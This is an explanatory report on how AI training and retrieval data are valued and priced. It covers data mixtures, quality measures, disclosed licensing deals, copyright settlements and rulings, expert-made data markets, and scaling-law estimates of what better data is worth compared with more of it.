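# How Training and Retrieval Data Should Be Valued When Its Quality Is Uneven

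## What does an AI company get when it pays for content?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text, most of which other people wrote. AI companies take much of that text from the open web without paying. They pay to license some newspaper archives, books and scientific journals, and they hire specialists to write new material. Some agreements also let a chatbot look up a publisher's pages while it answers a question.

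The question is whether the price of content reflects how much it helps a model behave correctly and safely. A publisher that checks its facts carefully might expect to earn more than one that does not. Whether it should, and whether it does, depends on how the buyer uses the text, what the buyer means by quality, and which of several sums of money the price tracks.

### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

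*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) explains that data can shape a model either during training or as context that the model receives along with a question. A model learns such different things from a document in the early and late stages of training that it makes sense to count these stages as separate uses, which gives three uses in total.

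Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes (each about three quarters of an English word), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. Developers track progress with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

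A single document is a tiny part of a model's training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose full training data is public. Its pretraining text contains 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Some newer models use more. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of 20 trillion.

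At that scale developers tune the data mixture, the proportions in which they draw on different sources. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents the mixture as weights k₁, …, kₙ, one for each source, that are nonnegative and sum to 1. Each weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that source, and the best mixture gives the trained model the lowest loss on text held back for testing. Training a full-size model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute. Ettinger and colleagues instead trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the weights, and searched for the weights with the best predicted result. In the final mix, web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Wikipedia's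 share is small mostly because there is so little of it. A small source may not affect a model at all during pretraining, however good it is, and the Olmo team thought it better to save such sources for a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens that follows.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much a model can learn from one more document. They invented 2,048 facts that the models could not have learned elsewhere, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added paraphrases of these facts to the pretraining text at different rates and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Without any mentions, the models scored at about chance. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of mentions, so early mentions raised accuracy far more than late ones. Mentions in another language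 hardly helped. In a small English–Arabic model, reading a fact in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the test.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds a similar pattern with real facts, whose frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls them. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models could also apply a fact more accurately after varied restatements and questions than after the same sentence repeated. A page that repeats a famous fact therefore adds almost nothing, while a page on an obscure subject adds something, though perhaps too little for the model to recall it.

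Post-training comes next and uses much less text. The developer shows the model chosen examples, or rewards it for good answers, to shape how it responds. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, examine the idea that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. They point to earlier work in which 1,000 examples made a pretrained model good at following instructions. In their own experiments, as little as 151 kilobytes of added information, about the size of one photograph, was enough to adapt models to perform well on some tasks. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more post-training, which suggests that models do learn new things at this stage.

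A few examples also seem to have a large effect on safety. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a small number of safety-critical examples can offset much of the harm that fine-tuning for another task does to a model's safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares 1,449 post-training methods that AI agents devised to reduce faults such as social bias and hallucination. For most of the faults, the methods with more training data scored no better. But the comparison is observational and the better methods also differed in other respects, so more data might still have helped any one of them.

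In retrieval, software searches for documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model to draw on, without changing the model's parameters. A single page can determine the answer, but the model still has to use it properly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, giving 14 models an old medical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change 98.0% of the time but incorporated the whole revision in only 77.9% of cases. Its advice was clinically correct 91.6% of the time, so about one answer in twelve was wrong even though the model had been given the right text.

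### What "quality" can mean

Lists of what makes data good vary. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, uniqueness and validity as the usual core, while *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) scores text on eleven dimensions, including spelling and conciseness. A buyer who cares about reliability (how consistently a system gives correct answers and avoids harmful ones) needs to distinguish six properties: factual accuracy, coverage of rare subjects, originality, freshness, clean format and freedom from harmful material.

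In 2025 the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder, was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to illustrate the danger of outdated knowledge, since a model that still recommends the drug could delay a suitable alternative. Suppose a developer finds the 2025 guideline, a copy of the previous edition on another website, and a forum thread in which patients discuss the change.

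The guideline is accurate and current, but its format may be poor. Ettinger and colleagues discarded PDFs that were more than 30% tables, and a guideline could easily exceed that limit. The guideline also has gaps. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, observes that guidelines set generic standards and typically offer no alternative for patients who don't follow the recommended treatment.

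The copy was accurate when somebody made it, and it may well be the cleaner text. It has no originality, because it matches the old edition word for word. Such duplicates are common on the web. Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of the pages left after their first filters were exact duplicates. Among near-identical pages, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, whichever site it came from. This method can remove a publisher's own page from the training data and keep somebody else's copy. For retrieval, the copy is harmful because it presents withdrawn advice in an official body's wording.

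The thread is likely to be badly spelled and full of amateur advice, some of it dangerous. But it could be fresher than the other two and better on rare cases, because someone might mention the withdrawal within days and a patient might describe the situation that the guideline does not cover.

New information can also be at a disadvantage because models can favour whatever is most common. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that outdated medical information is inherently more common than new information. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 questions from differences between editions of guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-5, answering from memory, chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the superseded advice 15.1% of the time. Across models, accuracy fell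 steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because new advice appears on fewer pages, which would fit the experiment with the invented facts.

False statements in training text lead to false answers, according to *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026). But no developer can check the facts in billions of documents. Many developers instead use small classifiers to score each document's quality, and these scores depend heavily on style. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to favour text that resembles question-and-answer and chat collections. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to preserve the information. Average scores rose on all three classifiers tested,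 and roughly 5 to 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, although the rewriting had made none of them more accurate. Such filters do improve test results, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes much of the gain to the removal of bad text. A publisher whose articles already pass the filter may get no further credit for fact-checking them.

### Contribution, cost and price

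People arguing about what data is "worth" tend to confuse five amounts: what the data adds to the model, what it cost to make, what its owner could earn from it elsewhere, what a lawsuit would cost the buyer, and the price the two sides agree on.

How much a dataset helps depends on the buyer as much as on the data. Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024), in *Selling Training Data*, imagine two companies with safety classifiers, programs that check a chatbot's responses before release. Company A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and lets through 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Company B's flags 16 and lets through 44. With equal numbers of safe and harmful responses, both are right 70% of the time. A seller offers data that would correct 55% of the false alarms and all of the misses. Company A's accuracy would rise to 95.5% and Company B's, by the same arithmetic, to 96.4%. Company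 A can do better by first resetting its classifier to let every response through. This lowers its accuracy to 50%, but all its errors are then misses, which the new data corrects, raising its accuracy to 100%.

Because the seller in the example cannot stop buyers from making such adjustments, it earns most by offering everyone the complete dataset at the same price, although a third type of buyer would have paid more. So the price need not reflect how much the data contributes, even in a simple model where the seller knows how buyers' needs vary.

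The value of additional data also depends on what the buyer already has. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which draws on fieldwork among people who procure data for AI, describes each new batch as worth less to a buyer with a large stock. In medicine, rare cases can be worth much more than additional common ones.

The cost of making content has little to do with what an AI company gets when it pays for it. Clinical guidelines typically take years to write, but digital goods are costly only the first time, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, and copies are free. Data is also largely non-rival, which means that one company's use leaves just as much for the next, so every AI company in the world can train on the same archive at once. However, *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) notes that data goes stale, contamination can spoil it, and exclusive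 access commands a higher price because the data's value declines as more buyers get access. Still, the owner has already spent the money by the time a buyer appears, and one more licence costs almost nothing to grant. The cost of production matters in the long run, since owners who cannot recover it will eventually make less content.

Owners care more immediately about their other income, from subscriptions, advertising, sales and further licences. Selling to AI companies could reduce that income, even though content is non-rival and can be sold to many buyers, because a chatbot's answer can replace a visit to the source. Wührl and colleagues cite reports that human traffic to original sites has declined. An owner who expects a licence to speed up that decline will want compensation for it.

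A buyer may be paying for legal safety. AI companies argue that the American doctrine of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, covers their training, but the law is unsettled. A licence removes the risk of a suit, regardless of the archive's quality.

Some simple algebra shows how these sums limit the price, p. Let r be the least the owner will accept, given what it stands to lose elsewhere. Let v be the value in money of what the content adds, beyond what the buyer already holds or can get cheaply. And let ℓ be the expected cost of taking the content without permission. The owner refuses anything below r. The buyer will not pay more than v, because it could go without. If the text is on the open web, a buyer that looks only at money will not pay more than ℓ either, because it could take the text and bear the risk. Any deal for future use must then satisfy

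r ≤ p ≤ min(v, ℓ).

When ℓ is less than v, better fact-checking raises v but not the highest possible price. This limit does not apply to text that the buyer cannot reach without a licence, and a settlement over past copying can add a payment unrelated to v.

Cheap substitutes lower v itself. The data for Arcee's Trinity model includes more than 8 trillion machine-written tokens, most of them rephrased web text. About 70% of the pretraining data for Motif 3 came from a collection that the chipmaker NVIDIA released publicly. Sellers of general prose compete with both kinds of data. Sellers of rare or very recent information face less of this competition, since rephrasing old pages does not produce new facts.

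Measuring v is also difficult. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that machine-learning research measures the contribution of data in technical units such as prediction scores, with no agreed way to convert them into money. Those units also don't necessarily track reliability. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether the text is true or false. If the test text contains many copies of a withdrawn guideline, a model can lower its loss by learning the outdated advice.

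## What have AI companies paid for data, and what explains the prices?

Known prices range from about two cents for a stock photograph to more than $250 million for five years of a news group's articles, but most deals are secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly announced deals, with amounts for only 16. Those amounts total $677.3 million, using the low end of any range. Rob Kelly, who once ran a business licensing magazine articles, keeps a longer list. In Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), Kelly reports a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one.

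Estimates of the whole market are too inconsistent to be much help. Quartz reports one estimate of $3.59 billion for all AI training datasets in 2025, and another of $4.8 billion for licensed datasets alone.

### Prices for news, forums, images and books

Some sellers have published their own figures. For many of the best-known deals there are only press reports.

| Content | Seller and buyer | Price | Who gave the figure |
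|---|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits | Press |
| News | News Corp and Meta (2026) | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Press |
| News | New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Press |
| News | Axel Springer and OpenAI | About $13 million a year for three years | Press |
| News | Financial Times and OpenAI | $5–10 million a year | Press |
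| Forum posts | Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | Press |
| Forum posts | Reddit, all licences at its 2024 share sale | $203 million over two to three years | Company |
| Images | Shutterstock, all AI licences | $104 million in 2023; $138 million expected for 2024 | Company |
| Images | Freepik and unnamed AI firms | About $6 million for 200 million images | Press |
| Books | HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Authors Guild |
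| Books | Wiley and an unnamed company | $23 million, once | Company |
| Journals and textbooks | Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | Over $10 million at first, then recurring payments to 2027 | Company |

The most reliable numbers come from companies that report to shareholders. Reddit disclosed the $203 million in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Wiley's interim chief executive told investors that the $23 million was a one-time payment for previously published academic and professional books. Wiley later made a second deal worth $21 million. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million in AI revenue for the year of its Microsoft deal.

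A company's accounts can also support a price reported in the press. The magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith reportedly receives at least $16 million a year from its deal with OpenAI. According to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, Dotdash Meredith's parent company told investors that licensing revenue rose by about $4.1 million in the third quarter of 2024, mostly because of OpenAI. Over four quarters, that would come to about $16.4 million.

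The largest news figures are less certain. Both News Corp numbers come from the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. The newspaper wrote that the OpenAI deal "could be worth" more than $250 million, including credits for the use of OpenAI's technology, so the cash portion is smaller by an unknown amount. The deal also excludes News Corp's book publisher HarperCollins and its news database Factiva. Reported values also differ for the deal with Axel Springer, the German publisher of Politico and Business Insider. Quartz's figure comes to $39 million over three years, while Kelly gives $25 million.

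Meta started buying later. It signed seven news deals in December 2025, including ones with CNN, Fox News and USA Today, then added News Corp in March 2026 and Condé Nast by November (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Its partners have disclosed little about the terms. People Inc., formerly Dotdash Meredith, calls its agreement "all-you-can-eat" flat access. The company named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors to $52.7 million of quarterly "licensing and other" revenue, which sets an upper limit on Meta's payment for that quarter but does not give the price.

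### How buyers pay, and whom

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas surveyed deals from 2020 to 2025 and described six pricing forms, including the four below. In per-unit pricing, the buyer pays a set amount for each item, such as $5,000 for a HarperCollins title, €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track or $1 to $4 for a minute of unpublished video. In aggregate licensing, the usual form for large deals, the buyer pays a fixed fee for access to a whole archive or feed for a limited time. In service-based pricing, the buyer pays a company such as Scale AI to label, clean or check data. In commissioning, the buyer pays people to create new data to its specification.

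The other two forms involve no payment for the content itself. Public collections, such as the web page archive Common Crawl, are free to use and hold down the price of any data they can replace. In an implicit exchange, people get a free or subsidised service whose terms let the operator use what they write.

Archives mostly sell by the unit or for an aggregate fee, and either way a careful article usually earns no more than a careless one. Some contracts add a variable payment. Kelly, who examined 44 deals, says most combine a fixed payment with a variable one, and *Time*'s chief operating officer said of its AI revenue that "a lot of it is variable". Jia and colleagues find no sign in the public record that news licences include royalties tied to use, but that conclusion seems too broad given this evidence. Variable payments in these contracts depend on how much the buyer uses the content,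 or on performance measures that the parties rarely describe, so an inaccurate article on a popular subject could still earn a lot.

Writers and photographers often receive nothing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count 7 deals out of 24 that pay the original creators. HarperCollins splits its $5,000 evenly with the author, and *Le Monde* gives journalists 25% of its AI revenue, a share they won through their union. The count is rough because the 24 include corporate takeovers and a free dataset, and their table lists several of the supposedly non-paying deals, including Taylor & Francis's, as unclear. Kazlauskas also has a commercial interest in the subject, since she runs Vana, a company that pools personal data and pays the people who supply it.

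In a larger sample of 73 deals, Jia and colleagues found only 6 that mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those has a public amount, $2,500. Reddit paid its volunteer contributors none of the $203 million. Of the 73 deals, 26 cover news, 16 images, 15 academic work and 14 users' posts.

Jia and colleagues argue that a lump sum leaves the people who made the data with no financial stake in its quality. They did not measure this effect, and the argument applies better to some sellers than to others. The books in Wiley's one-time sale had already been published, so the payment could not improve them. A newspaper with a three-year contract still has reason to maintain quality, because it has to think about renewal and keep its readers. The argument is strongest for individual contributors, who usually get no share of the first payment or the renewal.

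### From training rights to live access

Early deals mostly gave buyers archives to train on, while newer ones more often supply current articles for retrieval. Kelly's June 2026 list of 91 public deals includes 2 from 2023 that provided live access or attribution, 11 from 2024, and 18 from 2025. For the whole of 2026, Kelly projected 34 such deals out of 36.

By September the list had grown to 99. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly estimated that roughly 40 to 50% of deals emphasized training, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included it. Both counts come from the same spreadsheet, so they do not confirm each other. A single contract can also grant both kinds of right. But the announcements have changed too. Neither the *Washington Post* nor the *Guardian* mentioned training when it announced its agreement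 with OpenAI.

An AI company may need to buy an archive only once to train a model, but a chatbot that answers questions about today's news needs new text every day. Kelly also notes that news publishers account for 48 of the 91 deals, and concludes that AI companies value constantly updated text more than static archives. The number of deals alone can't establish that, because news publishers also sue often, and AI companies might sign deals with them to avoid lawsuits. In *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, Tobitt (2026) counts about a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023, led by the *New York Times*, and about six against the AI search company Perplexity.

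Payment terms are changing more slowly than the rights being licensed. Amazon pays Reach, publisher of the *Mirror* and the *Express*, according to use, and Reddit has discussed a similar arrangement with Google and OpenAI, but Meta pays People Inc. a flat fee. Some sellers also get customers as part of the deal. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in the chatbot's answer that lets users ask a local business for a quote.

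### What copying without permission costs

Courts largely determine the expected cost of copying without permission, which limits the price of a licence for anything on the open web. They also determine what an owner can hope to win by refusing a deal and suing.

Suppose a company has already copied a book without permission. The owner has a 30% chance of winning $10,000 in court, and a trial would cost each side $500. The owner can expect $3,000 less costs, and should refuse any settlement below $2,500. The company expects to lose $3,000 plus costs, and should refuse to pay more than $3,500. With a chance q of an award A, and costs c on each side, a settlement s satisfies

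qA − c ≤ s ≤ qA + c.

What the book taught the model appears nowhere in this range unless it affects the award.

The largest settlement came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that three authors brought in 2024. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Another judge gave final approval in July 2026, and ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The settlement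 is more than twice the total disclosed for the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected.

A book of about 130,000 tokens would earn 2.3 cents a token at that rate:

$3,000 ÷ 130,000 ≈ $0.023.

The settlement figure is not a market price for training text, because Anthropic was paying for piracy and had to delete the files. At the $5,000 Microsoft paid to license a HarperCollins title, a book of the same length costs 3.8 cents a token, of which the author receives 1.9 cents. The two prices are similar, but Microsoft bought permission to train on the book, while Anthropic settled a claim over copies it could not keep.

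Neither price could apply to pretraining as a whole. At 2.3 cents a token, the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would cost about $137 billion. Images are far cheaper, at 2 to 4 cents each from Freepik. Both book prices are also roughly uniform, so a careless diet book would earn about as much as a well-checked medical textbook.

The *Bartz* ruling weakened the position of authors who want to charge for training. If training on a lawfully acquired book is legal, a company may be able to buy one copy instead of a $5,000 licence. But the ruling does not bind other judges, and The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) notes that the two federal judges in California who have considered AI training did not fully agree.

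A later ruling reached the opposite result on different facts. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the first US appeal about copyright and AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Ross wanted to build a competing service. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Ross's contractors prepared about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the best answers were often the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

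The court held that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying of them was not fair use. Ross never showed them to its customers, but it used them for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free judicial opinions instead. The court said that ease, "unlike necessity", does not justify copying.

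The decision makes it legally riskier to copy skilled editorial work in order to compete with its publisher. It offers less protection to accuracy, because the court asked whether editors had made creative choices in selecting and describing legal points, and copyright does not cover the underlying facts, however much it cost to check them. Ross's system also did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases almost immediately.

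Licensing deals can make it more expensive to copy data without a licence. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the lower court took into account harm to Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data. Under that reasoning, each licence an AI company signs helps show that a market exists and that copying without payment damages it. If other courts accept this, early deals will make it more expensive for AI companies to refuse later ones.

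How much a source contributes has become a legal question too. In a lawsuit over song lyrics, Anthropic has said it has no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers reply that this defeats its fair-use defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Calling a source unnecessary helps a company negotiate over price but could hurt it in court. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge was still pressing Anthropic for clear answers in late October 2026 and called its fair-use arguments "slippery".

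### Which explanations fit the prices?

Google reportedly pays Reddit six to twelve times as much each year as OpenAI pays the *Financial Times*, the reverse of what we would expect if accuracy set the price. The difference could still reflect how much each source contributes, because Reddit has far more text and its users discuss subjects that no newspaper covers. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that its collection had become "bigger" and "more essential" since the first deals, although he was also preparing to renegotiate them. These prices are consistent with buyers paying for volume and coverage, with no sign of a premium for fact-checking.

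Legal risk clearly matters in some cases. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, and Jia and colleagues link 4 of their 73 deals to litigation. But if fear of lawsuits over training were the main reason to buy, interest should have fallen after the *Bartz* ruling. Kelly's count dipped in 2025 but was heading for a new high in 2026. The newer deals mostly concern live access, which the ruling did not address, so legal risk may still explain part of their price. It does not explain Shutterstock's first AI deals well, since they date from 2021, before the current wave of lawsuits.

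Exclusivity explains very little about the prices. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify News Corp's agreement with OpenAI as exclusive and say that this raised the price. But whatever exclusivity OpenAI bought did not stop News Corp from signing a similar deal with Meta, a direct competitor, less than two years into the five-year term. Meta agreed to pay up to $50 million a year, about the same as OpenAI's annual average. The other exclusive transactions in the survey are purchases of companies or of large stakes in them, and Kelly finds that most content licences are non-exclusive.

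The Axel Springer deal is better evidence for the value of fresh content, because it includes two payments between the same publisher and buyer. OpenAI agreed to pay a one-off fee for training on existing material and a larger fee under an annual licence. Wiley's one-time sale of old books for $23 million also suggests that fresh content is worth more, since News Corp reportedly receives more than twice that in one year. But an annual news licence usually covers the right to show summaries and quotations as well as access to new articles. The buyer may be paying for those display rights or for legal safety, so the larger fee does not measure the value of freshness alone.

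Bargaining power seems to explain much of the remaining difference in prices. Kelly describes licensing revenue as close to pure profit, so a publisher would often accept much less than the buyer could afford. The price between those two amounts depends on the publisher's size, lawyers and alternatives. News Corp has all three, but Kelly says mid-sized publishers are squeezed because they lack the lawyers of the largest groups and have more to lose than small sites that mainly want people to find them. Individuals have the least bargaining power, and Vana's contributors typically receive a few dollars each.

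Prices also depend on what buyers have agreed to pay in other deals. The Associated Press reportedly has a clause that lets it reset its OpenAI deal if another publisher gets better terms. The *New York Times* had a $100 million arrangement with Google before it sued OpenAI, and Kelly thinks that arrangement taught the newspaper what its content was worth. An early price that reflected leverage more than quality could therefore influence many later ones.

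Too few prices have been disclosed to separate these explanations statistically, and large publishers tend to have more text, more current news and better lawyers. Testing whether accuracy affects price would require prices for sources of similar size and legal strength but different accuracy, and the public deals don't allow that comparison.

### The market in expert-made data

Data that specialists write for post-training sells on different terms. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI connect AI developers with specialists who write examples and assess answers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite a September 2025 press report that put Mercor's revenue at an annual rate of $450 million. That is nine times the average annual value of News Corp's OpenAI deal and about two thirds of all the disclosed money in Jia and colleagues' collection.

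Much of the revenue at such companies pays for work, so it is not comparable with a publisher's licensing income. AI companies usually pay an hourly rate for the specialist plus a charge for the platform, which organises the work and checks its quality. Expert data is expensive partly because specialists must be paid for the time it takes to make, such as a week spent writing difficult chemistry problems, whereas an old textbook only has to be copied. A high price is therefore not by itself evidence that the data improves a model more than an archive would.

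Chegg, a homework-help company, now licenses to AI companies the answers its experts wrote for students. Licensing less than 5% of its library brought in $11 million in the first half of 2025. The answers are expert work, but unlike with commissioned work, Chegg had already paid for them and the buyers could not choose the questions.

A buyer that commissions data can check its accuracy. For example, it could ask for questions about recently withdrawn drugs, have a second doctor review each answer, and reject a batch with too many mistakes before paying for the next. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas include quality assurance in the price of both commissioned data and labelling services, so customers are paying at least partly for correctness. They do not report how many errors the checks catch, and a reviewer can miss an error by sharing the first specialist's mistaken belief.

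Prices for newly commissioned work are easier to interpret than payments to newspapers. A newspaper deal may combine access to articles, the right to quote them and protection from a lawsuit, whereas commissioned work comes with no old copyright claim to settle. A developer that keeps ordering more probably expects the data to be worth at least its price, though it may be judging that worth by test scores or sales rather than safety.

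Buyers of archives seldom say that they check whether the content is correct. Kelly lists seven subjects that come up repeatedly in content licences: payment, the scope of the content, display rights, access to AI tools, technical delivery, contract clauses and length. The examples include live feeds, usage reports and logos beside the answer. None of these concerns error rates or requires a publisher to send corrections to its articles. The contracts are private and may contain such terms, but neither side has advertised them.

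## How much is better training data worth compared with more of it?

A developer who wants a lower loss can train on more text or on better text. Researchers compare the two with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The best-known formula comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

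L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited number of parameters and unlimited text, since even a perfect model can't always predict the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. A and B determine how large these terms are, while the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

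*Scaling Laws Revisited* gives the 2022 constants for the data term as B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. At one trillion tokens, the term is

410.7 / (10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.179.

Doubling the text to two trillion tokens lowers it to 0.148. Doubling from ten trillion tokens lowers it from 0.094 to 0.077, which is about half as large a drop for ten times as much new text.

These constants come from older runs by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used at most 400 billion tokens, so both examples extrapolate well beyond that range. Later studies mostly keep the form of the law and fit new constants to their own models and text.

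### Counting quality as extra tokens

*Scaling Laws Revisited* adds a quality score, Q, which is 1 for clean text and closer to 0 for damaged text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g).

The exponent g measures how strongly the loss depends on quality. In this formula, D tokens of quality Q give the same loss as D × Q^(g/b) clean tokens. Researchers call this adjusted number effective tokens and use it to treat a cleaner source as if it were a larger one.

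To estimate g, the researchers trained small models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text, replacing half of the tokens with random ones in up to half of the documents. Their estimates of b and g were almost equal, at 0.396 and 0.401, so a collection with half its documents damaged was worth about as much as a clean collection half its size. This suggests that the model learned almost nothing from a damaged document, even though half of its tokens were intact. In a second experiment, on translation, a half-damaged collection was worth more, about 62% of a clean one. Random tokens are a crude substitute for bad writing and a worse one for factual errors, which can be fluent.

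Effective tokens have a direct implication for price. Suppose a buyer already has D effective tokens and considers a small source of d tokens, each worth q effective tokens. Adding the source lowers the loss by approximately

bB × qd / D^(b+1).

A buyer who pays in proportion to this reduction pays twice as much per token for a source that is twice as good per token. Under the formula, new text also loses value as the buyer's stock grows. With b = 0.28, a buyer with ten times as much text gains about a nineteenth as much from each additional token, because 10^1.28 is about 19.

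Free text can lower the maximum price much further. Suppose a book of 130,000 tokens is worth as much for training as 260,000 tokens of free web text. A developer could use the web text instead, and the only extra cost would be the computing for 130,000 more tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 7.8 × 10^16 extra operations for a model with 100 billion parameters. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would finish them in 195 seconds, at a cost of 11 cents. Even if the book were worth ten times its length in web text, it would save the developer less than $1.

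Microsoft's payment of $5,000 for a HarperCollins title is therefore hard to explain by a general improvement in one model's loss. The price makes more sense if the company wanted something that free text lacks, or protection from a lawsuit. The calculation also assumes that the developer can always find more free text of ordinary quality, which becomes less realistic as models grow.

### Filtering and rewriting at a fixed budget

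Two well-known filtered collections of web text date from 2024. The DataComp-LM project kept about 1% of the text in Common Crawl, which left 3.8 trillion tokens, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). The FineWeb-Edu team filtered pages with a classifier that scores their educational value from 0 to 5.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared such collections by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaging each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. It also tested rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web pages or converts them into another format. In those runs, half of the training text was rewritten and half was original high-scoring pages.

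| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web pages with educational scores of 0 or 1 | 8.83 |
| Web pages with educational scores of 4 or 5 | 11.82 |
| DataComp-LM's filtered web pages | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in Wikipedia's style | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |

The models' scores are low because the models are small and were trained on little text, but the differences between the scores are large. Choosing high-scoring pages over low-scoring ones added three points with no extra training. DataComp-LM's filter added almost two more. Much of the benefit therefore depends on which definition of quality a developer uses.

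Rewriting pages helped most when it changed their format. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewriting pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English to aggressive filtering. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, training on pages rewritten in that style gave slightly lower scores than training on DataComp-LM's filtered pages. Rewriting pages as maths problems or tables gave better scores, though part of the advantage may come from their resemblance to the tests, which include maths word problems and questions about tables.

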